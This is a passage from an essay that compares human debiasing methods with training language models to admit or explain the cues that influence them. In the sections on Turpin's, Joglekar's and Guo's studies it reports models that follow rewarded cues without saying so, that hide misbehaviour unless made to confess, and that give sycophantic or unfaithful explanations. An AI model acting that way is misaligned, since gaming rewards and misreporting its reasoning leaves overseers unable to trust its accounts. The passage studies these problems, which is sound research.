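| Debiasing games | Making decisions and getting feedback | Shown in people | In people, for general self-ratings only |
| Consistency training | Practising answers that a cue has not affected | Shown in models | Only indirectly |
| Admission training | Practising reasoning that acknowledges a cue | Not shown | Shown in models |
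| Confessions | Rewarding honest reports about a finished answer | Not shown | Modest gain in models |
| Self-explanation training | Practising explanations that researchers can check | Not shown | Shown in models, on narrow tasks |

### Arguing for the other side

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attribute several biases to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test a first impression of someone's personality. Someone who suspects a stranger is outgoing, for example, may ask about parties and never about quiet evenings. Lord and colleagues told some participants to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling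 people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The people told to be fair knew what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please them can't easily explain the result. Perhaps the instruction had less effect because most people think they are already being fair, and because it gives them nothing specific to do.

The method also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, in which a number such as an asking price pulls later estimates towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. But an expert could list those arguments, give a better estimate and still sincerely deny that the asking price influenced her.

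Researchers have mostly given language models the weaker instruction. Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts, for example, all warned against bias but didn't prevent it. Christian and Mazor came closer to the stronger instruction by asking models what they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender. That still isn't arguing for the opposite decision, which none of the hiring and lending experiments asked models to do.

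Asking a model for the opposite case might not work in the same way. Writing an essay about Putin shifted GPT-4o's later ratings of him, so writing a paragraph in favour of a loan might push a model towards approval whether or not it was biased against the applicant. A fair test would ask for the opposite case on both Miguel's application and a copy that omits his religion. If the request shifted both answers equally, it would be persuading the model rather than correcting a bias.

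### Teaching people to distrust introspection

Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, argues that people look for bias in other people's actions, but look for their own bias by searching their thoughts for a biased motive. Bias often leaves no trace in those thoughts, so they often find none.

In one experiment, Pronin and Matthew Kugler told participants that they had done badly on a test of social intelligence, then had them think aloud about whether the test was any good. Only 3 of the 27 showed any awareness that their score might be biasing them. Observers saw more bias in participants who criticised the test more harshly (a correlation of 0.48), but participants' ratings of their own bias were only weakly correlated with their harshness (0.17). Hearing the participants' recorded thoughts made no difference to the observers.

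Pronin and Kugler then tested the effect of teaching by giving some students an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, on how unnoticed cues guide behaviour and why introspection misses them. Its examples included Nisbett and Wilson's work. Other students read an unrelated scientific article. In what seemed to be a separate study, all of them rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates. Students who had read the unrelated article showed the usual bias blind spot, meaning that they thought themselves less biased than other people, but those who had read about introspection didn't.

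These students had a more accurate picture of themselves, but only a very general one. A lender who knows she is about as biased as her classmates is no better able to tell whether religion affected a particular loan. The experiment also didn't test whether the students' decisions became less biased. In Uhlmann and Cohen's study, the evaluators most confident of their own objectivity were especially likely to discriminate against women. This is a hint that the students' decisions might have improved, but making someone less confident might not make her fairer.

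Pronin reports that direct warnings about bias have had mixed success. She suspects that they fail when people understand a bias but don't realize it can work unnoticed. She suggests that teachers who mark papers without names may do so because they know they wouldn't notice a bias if they had one. If so, teaching people that bias can go unnoticed may be most useful for persuading them to accept blinding or commit to criteria in advance, since neither requires them to detect the bias.

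Models also have something like a blind spot. Those in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted that they would behave less harmfully than other AI agents. A direct counterpart to the teaching experiment would put a summary of the research on unfaithful explanations in the context window and ask again, but there seems to be no published test of this. The closest is Mehta's instruction to check for hints and report them, which made models more likely to report hints, often ones that weren't there.

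### Having to justify a decision

Psychologists call the pressure to justify one's views to others "accountability." Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think. For example, if an employer asks managers to explain every hiring decision, the managers may decide more fairly, or they may make the same decisions and justify them better.

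Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. To help, accountability has to begin before the decision, and people must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. They must also expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, because if they know what the audience thinks, they can just agree with it.

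Accountability has reduced several biases under the right conditions. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, list earlier experiments in which it stopped people from giving too much weight to the first evidence they saw in a legal case, and made them more realistic about how likely they were to be right. But their own experiment shows that accountability can also make a bias worse.

In one experiment, 160 students predicted the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. People usually make less extreme predictions when they are given irrelevant facts, as though those facts were evidence that the person is average. This effect was stronger among students who expected to justify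 their predictions.

Those students also responded more strongly when the extra facts were relevant, so they weren't just being cautious. Accountability seemed to change their thinking as well as their answers. It made them use more of the information but didn't make them better at judging which of it was useful. For Miguel's application, that could mean paying more attention to his religion.

Most requests for a self-explanation don't meet Tetlock's conditions. They come after the choice, when the person already has something to defend.

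The closest tests on models have been disappointing. In Karvonen and Marks's study, having to give reasons first made models fairer, but not when the prompt also told them to be selective. In Mehta's study, models were hardly more open about hints when told that researchers were monitoring them. Neither study told a model to expect questions from an auditor whose views it couldn't guess. A model that can tell what the user thinks is likely to be sycophantic.

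### Practice and feedback

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce bias. In the first experiment, 243 people either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. Both covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports what one already believes) and the tendency to attribute people's behaviour to their character instead of their situation. The game also had players make decisions that could elicit these biases, then gave them feedback on how biased they had been and more practice.

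The figures below are Cohen's *d* for the fall in bias since before the training.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, two months later | Video, same day | Video, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. That can't explain why the game did better than the video, since the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. A second experiment on three other biases also found large reductions, but the video did almost as well as the game.

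People who played the game showed less bias than people who watched the video, even though they improved less at recognising the three biases. On a 100-point recognition test, the game players' scores rose from 36 to 59 and the video watchers' from 35 to 69. Someone may learn to talk fluently about bias, and so become better at admitting to it believably, without becoming much less biased.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the training helped outside the laboratory by offering the same game to business students in Paris. In a class that seemed unrelated to the game, 290 of them decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. A careful reading of two graphs showed that the engine would almost certainly fail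 in the cold, but the story and the potential winnings favoured racing.

Of the students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. That is a relative reduction of 19%, which matches the figure in the publisher's abstract but not the 29% in the article's text. The game seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still chose wrongly.

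The students picked their own training dates, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The effect remained after controlling for grades and similar measures, and it also appeared among students who had trained within three days before or after the class. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Of the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, but the group is too small to distinguish that reliably from 72.2%. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also notes that this is a single field experiment, which needs repeating elsewhere.

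The students also wrote down their reasons. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07), and this difference statistically accounted for their better decisions. But a student who has already decided to withdraw will naturally write fewer arguments for racing. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Nisbett and Wilson. The training improved the students' decisions, but nobody knows whether it made their explanations more truthful.

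### Training a model to ignore a cue or to admit it

The counterpart of practice in models is fine-tuning. In 2024, James Chua and colleagues published a method called bias-augmented consistency training. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a question without any misleading cue and kept its reasoning. Then they added a cue, such as a remark that the user favoured a particular answer, and trained the model to give the same reasoning as before. Training on one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and by an average of 37% for other kinds of cue.

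This successfully reduced the bias and indirectly helped the explanations, since an explanation loses nothing by omitting a cue that has no effect. But the model was trained on reasoning that never mentions the cue. If the cue later regains its influence, the model may be no more likely to mention it.

In a 2025 study, *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Miles Turpin and colleagues first trained a model on examples whose reasoning openly acknowledged a cue. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, and deliberately rewarded wrong answers that new cues pointed to. Afterwards, the model followed a cue without saying so in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% without the first stage and 99% when a debiasing method replaced that stage.

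The model trained to admit the influence of cues did so 94% of the time. If only 6% of its responses followed a cue without admitting it, the model must have followed a cue nearly every time. Admission training therefore improved its explanations, but its decisions were about as biased as they could be. The debiased model resisted the cues no better, because later training rewarded it for following them, and its earlier training had not taught it to mention them.

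*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), by Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, separates the two goals more explicitly. After answering, the model writes a confession, which reports whether it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. In tests, a version of GPT-5 often confessed to faults that its answer had hidden, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

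OpenAI also reported that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases, averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. A model that misbehaves half the time and fails to confess in about 9% of those cases would score 4.4%, as would one that misbehaves 10% of the time and fails to confess in 44% of those cases.

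Confessing is also different from explaining. "I ignored the word limit" can be true even if the model can't identify the reason, and any reader can check it against the answer. Turpin's method is closer to a faithful explanation because it concerns what caused the answer.

### Learning to describe internal computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, go further and train models on facts about their own activations. They used three kinds of question, each with an answer that researchers can establish independently:

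- **Features.** What sort of text activates this internal pattern? For a pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
- **Internal changes.** If activations from a sentence about Rome replace some of those from a sentence about Paris, does the output change, and to what?
- **Input changes.** If someone deletes a hint from the question, does the answer change, and to what?

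Tens of thousands of examples were enough for models to describe features they hadn't seen in training. Another model compared Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features with reference descriptions and scored them 76 out of 100. Without the training, the best of five attempts at each feature averaged 40. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features, scored 70, and a much larger Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 74. Li and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access, and they found the same pattern with the other two kinds of question.

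The advantage may come more from similarity between models than from being the same model. An older 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 77 on the newer model's features. Models with a different internal format also needed a translation step, and improving it raised the largest model's score from 64 to 74. On the less processed activations the gap was much wider, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 50, Qwen 21 and the large Llama 34. Li and colleagues also note that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the model that explains but not the model it describes.

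### When behaviour changes after the explanations were written

Self-explanation training could be useless if it changes the behavior that the model is learning to describe. Suppose a developer records that a model follows a hint and trains it to report this, but the training also happens to stop it from following the hint. The model would then report a behavior it no longer had.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model can learn to describe its current behaviour even when some of the explanations it was trained on are out of date. They asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and used each pair of answers to write a correct explanation, such as "without the hint, the answer would change to B". They then trained the model on these explanations, with a penalty for departing from its original answers. Its answers still drifted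 somewhat, so some of the explanations no longer matched its behaviour. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time.

They got similar results on two other tasks. The figure was 82% when the cue was whether a moral dilemma appeared in the first or third person, and 63% when the cue was the user's stated role in a request that the model might refuse. Without the penalty, the model's answers drifted much further, and its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new.

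Guo and colleagues think most of the explanations used in training have to stay true of the model as it changes. To test this, they kept rewriting the training explanations so that a fixed share was correct for the model at that moment. When at least 70% were correct, the model's own explanations followed its current behaviour, but at 60% or less they became completely inaccurate. Perhaps working out its own answer is the easiest way for a model to produce explanations that are usually right, and doing so no longer helps when too many of the training explanations are wrong.

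The hypothesis can't fully explain the results. Explanations taken from Llama agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, yet after training on them, Qwen still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's. However, its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's explanations differ from Qwen's in consistent ways, which may do less harm than random errors. A test that varied how fast the model learned also produced evidence against the hypothesis.

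The model could also explain behaviour that the explanation data never covered. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer nonsense questions about a fictitious world, but to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions from training and 79.8% of its answers to new ones. A model that had never seen such questions explained those answers only at chance level. In other tests they added friendly conversations, which tend to increase sycophancy, or examples of blunt refusals, and the explanations changed along with the behaviour.

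In all these tests, the model learned the new behaviour and the explanations in the same round of training. A developer who changes a model after explanation training can't assume that its explanations will reflect the change. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after training it to predict its own behaviour, its predictions only partly matched the new behaviour.

### Telling accurate admissions from plausible ones

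A model could learn from any of this training that admitting to influence is what people want to hear. Mention rates won't reveal the problem. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, and a hint changes 30 of each model's answers. The first model always reports that the hint influenced it, so its mention rate is 100%, but it is wrong about 70 answers. The second reports the influence for 24 of the 30 changed answers, a mention rate of 80%, and wrongly reports it for 7 of the other 70, so it is right about 87 answers. Mehta's instructed models behaved more like the first model.

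By this standard, Turpin's 94% needs a second figure, the share of unaffected answers in which the model also claims to have followed the cue. The reliability of confessions depends on how well their honesty can be judged, and a judge that reads the transcript can catch a broken rule but not an unmentioned influence that left no trace in the text. Joglekar and colleagues assume that confessing is easier for a model than inventing a cover story, and their evidence for this is strongest for flagrant misbehaviour.

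Guo's results are more convincing. The model's explanations had to state when a hint made no difference and what the answer would have been without it, so always admitting the hint's influence would have scored badly. Memorised explanations would have matched the model's old behaviour. The researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another, one place at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Places that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The good explanations therefore seem to share much of their cause with the answers.

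However, the question told the model which hint to consider. The model could answer by solving the problem again as though the hint weren't there, which is useful but doesn't reveal how the hint had its effect. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers got a similar question wrong when asked directly about position. We don't yet know whether Guo's model would mention a hint that nobody had asked about, which is what a rejected applicant would need.

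People can't easily get this kind of training. Players of the detective game learned how biased their choices were, but not whether they had correctly identified what caused those choices. To check that, a trainer would have to see the same player make the same choice without the cue and with no memory of the first attempt, or change one thing in the player's brain and see what happened to the explanation. Researchers can do both thousands of times with a model. The closest human version would use many choices instead of one. For example, Morris and colleagues could have shown people how far the weights they reported using to choose homes differed from the weights estimated from their choices, then let them try again with new homes. Plunkett and colleagues' models became more accurate after similar practice.

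Even for models, a trainer can check only the influences she has thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues' search for unverbalized biases could help, because its paired applications resemble the data that Guo and colleagues used. A lender could train a model to say whether it would have approved Miguel's loan without the sentence about his church, then test it on factors left out of the training. The lender would also need to run each application several times; otherwise she would be teaching the model to find reasons for decisions that had changed by chance.
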